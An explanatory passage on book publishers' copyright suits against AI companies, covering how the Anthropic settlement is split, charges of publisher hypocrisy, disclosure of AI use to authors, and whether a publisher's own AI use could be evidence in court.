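Publishers had brought about 10 coordinated suits against AI companies by September 2026, and authors had brought at least 15, according to a Publishers Weekly count relayed by Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). Some publishers were making deals with AI companies at the same time. A publisher can reasonably do both, because lawsuits give AI companies a reason to buy licences, and a licence shows that the companies could have paid.

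### How publishers and authors share the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate sites. Authors brought the suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but publishers also receive part of the money. The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The Rio Times reported that the payment comes to about $3,000 per book, before legal fees and costs.

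For most books from trade and university presses, authors and publishers split the payment equally unless one of them claims a different share. Textbooks have no default split because their contracts vary more. Authors who self-published or regained their rights from the publisher can claim the whole amount. If fees and costs took a fifth of the fund, a typical novelist and their publisher would each get $1,200.

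HarperCollins can claim a share for each of its books on the settlement's list. On the same assumptions, a publisher with 5,000 eligible books would get $6 million, though HarperCollins may have a quite different number. If staff are right about the Claude licences, HarperCollins is a customer of Anthropic and will probably also receive settlement money from it.

The author's half of the settlement would be less than half of the $2,500 reported for the Microsoft licence. But Microsoft paid for permission to use books in future, while Anthropic paid to end claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025. The settlement does not license the books for later training or cover claims about anything Claude writes.

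Two days before Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but he did not excuse Anthropic's pirated copies. The $1.5 billion therefore compensates authors and publishers for how Anthropic obtained their books, and describing it as payment for training Claude overstates what they won.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The author who complained to WIRED about publishers taking AI companies' settlement money while using AI said it felt "like they're feeding at both sides of the trough", according to The A.V. Club. The argument behind that complaint could run as follows:

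1. Publishers say in court that it is wrong to train AI on copyrighted books without permission or payment.
2. Their staff use chatbots from companies that trained AI this way.
3. A company that condemns a practice should not knowingly buy products made by it.
4. Publishers that do both are therefore hypocrites.

The first premise is true of Hachette and Macmillan. HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster have not sued AI developers, though both have gone to court over piracy. Taking settlement money is also different from suing, and authors take it too. An author whose novel is on the Anthropic settlement list would normally get half the payment for it.

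Publishers can reply that they object to unlicensed copying, not to AI. The plaintiffs write in the complaint that their case is "not a referendum on AI technologies", and they describe publishers as at the forefront of new technology, including AI. They also complain that Llama undermines AI products that journal publishers train on their own licensed articles. On this view, a publisher could sue one AI company for unlicensed copying and still use another company's AI. HarperCollins's licence to Microsoft fits this position because it involved permission and payment.

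This reply answers the broad charge that anyone suing Meta must avoid AI, but not the second premise, which is about particular chatbots. If a publisher believed that a chatbot's maker had also infringed copyright, using that chatbot would be harder to defend.

The publishers have reason to believe something like that about the best-known chatbots. Their complaint quotes a Meta employee who wrote that "everyone is using lib-gen", including Google and OpenAI. The employee may have been repeating gossip, but the publishers considered the message worth citing. The Spokesman-Review's *Publishers sue Meta, claiming it violated copyrights in training AI with their books* reports that court records also suggest Anthropic, Meta and others obtained books in bulk without asking the authors, sometimes from pirate sites. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books and cut off their spines to scan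 them, which Alsup considered fair use.

Claude is now easier to defend than ChatGPT on this point because Anthropic has paid for its pirated copies. Doing business with a company after it has settled a debt is normal, even if some authors think it paid too little. Authors' and news publishers' claims against OpenAI are still in court, where outside groups have filed more than 50 briefs (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*). No court has found that OpenAI's training was unlawful. But Hachette condemned Meta without waiting for a final ruling, so it can hardly argue that the lack of one clears its own suppliers.

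The third premise is too strict as it stands. Few people could avoid every product with a disputed history, and a publisher may not find an equally good chatbot with undisputed training data. But publishers could ask suppliers where they got the books they trained on, and choose tools trained on licensed text when those are good enough. A publisher that never asked would be ignoring, as a customer, a wrong it considers serious enough to sue over, but one that took these steps would have a reasonable defence.

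The charge of hypocrisy therefore fits Macmillan best, if its staff are right about Gemini. Macmillan is suing Meta over unlicensed training while reportedly trying to adopt Gemini, which Hachette says Google trained on unlicensed books. Hachette may be open to the same criticism, depending on which tools its employees use and what the company knows about them. HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster reportedly use or promote the disputed tools, but neither has publicly opposed AI developers in a way that would make this hypocritical.

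Accusing the publishers of hypocrisy wouldn't help Meta much either. If a Hachette publicist later used ChatGPT to write a press release, that wouldn't change whether Meta unlawfully copied N.K. Jemisin's *The Fifth Season*, one of the Hachette novels named in the complaint.

### The complaint that authors were not told

The complaint about disclosure is separate from the charge of hypocrisy. If a publisher had never sued anyone and used a chatbot trained only on licensed books, its authors could still object that it hadn't told them AI wrote their back-cover copy. A publisher that told its authors about every use of AI could still be a hypocrite for buying from companies it accuses of theft.

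HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft is a more useful comparison here than any lawsuit. HarperCollins asked each author before licensing a book for AI training, so it can evidently contact authors about AI when it needs to. It probably had to ask, because many authors keep the right to license their books for training, whereas publishers normally control the cover text. This explains the difference in treatment, but an author who received an email about training could reasonably have expected one about AI use in the cover text.

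In their complaint, Hachette and the other plaintiffs call a publisher the "guardian of an author's rights" and write that publishers represent and advocate for authors' interests. They are describing copyright, not publicity, and they don't promise in the complaint to disclose AI use. Still, an author might expect a publisher that describes its role this way to tell them that it had given part of their book to a chatbot.

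### Whether a publisher's AI use could become evidence

OpenAI has already tried to rely on a plaintiff's AI use in its defence. After The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of news articles in training, OpenAI asked for documents about the newspaper's AI products, its use of other companies' generative AI and its views on the technology. OpenAI argued that the documents were relevant to fair use.

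In November 2024, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused OpenAI's request for information about the newspaper's use of AI. She reasoned that the case was about OpenAI's copying and that the fair use factors did not call for such a broad inquiry. She compared it to a video game company's request, after being sued for infringement, for information about the gaming habits of the other side's employees.

Chhabria doesn't have to follow that order, but the same reasoning would apply to most of what WIRED reported. The publishers say Llama's output competes with their books. A chatbot-written press release for a Hachette novel is hardly evidence of whether Llama reduced the novel's sales. Meta would have a better case for seeing records of Hachette's use of Llama, since those would concern Meta's own product.

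Some documents about AI could matter as evidence about the market. If a Hachette editor had written in an email that AI-made travel guides were not hurting sales of the Moon series, Meta would want that email whether or not the editor had ever used a chatbot. The publishers might want HarperCollins's contract with Microsoft because it puts a price on permission to train on a book, but they would probably need a subpoena to get it, since HarperCollins is not a party to the case.

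A publisher's AI use would be much more relevant in a suit over its own covers or copy. If HarperCollins accused a rival of copying a book jacket, the rival could ask whether AI had made any of the artwork, because US copyright protects only the human contribution. The publisher might then have to disclose in court AI use that it had never told the author about.
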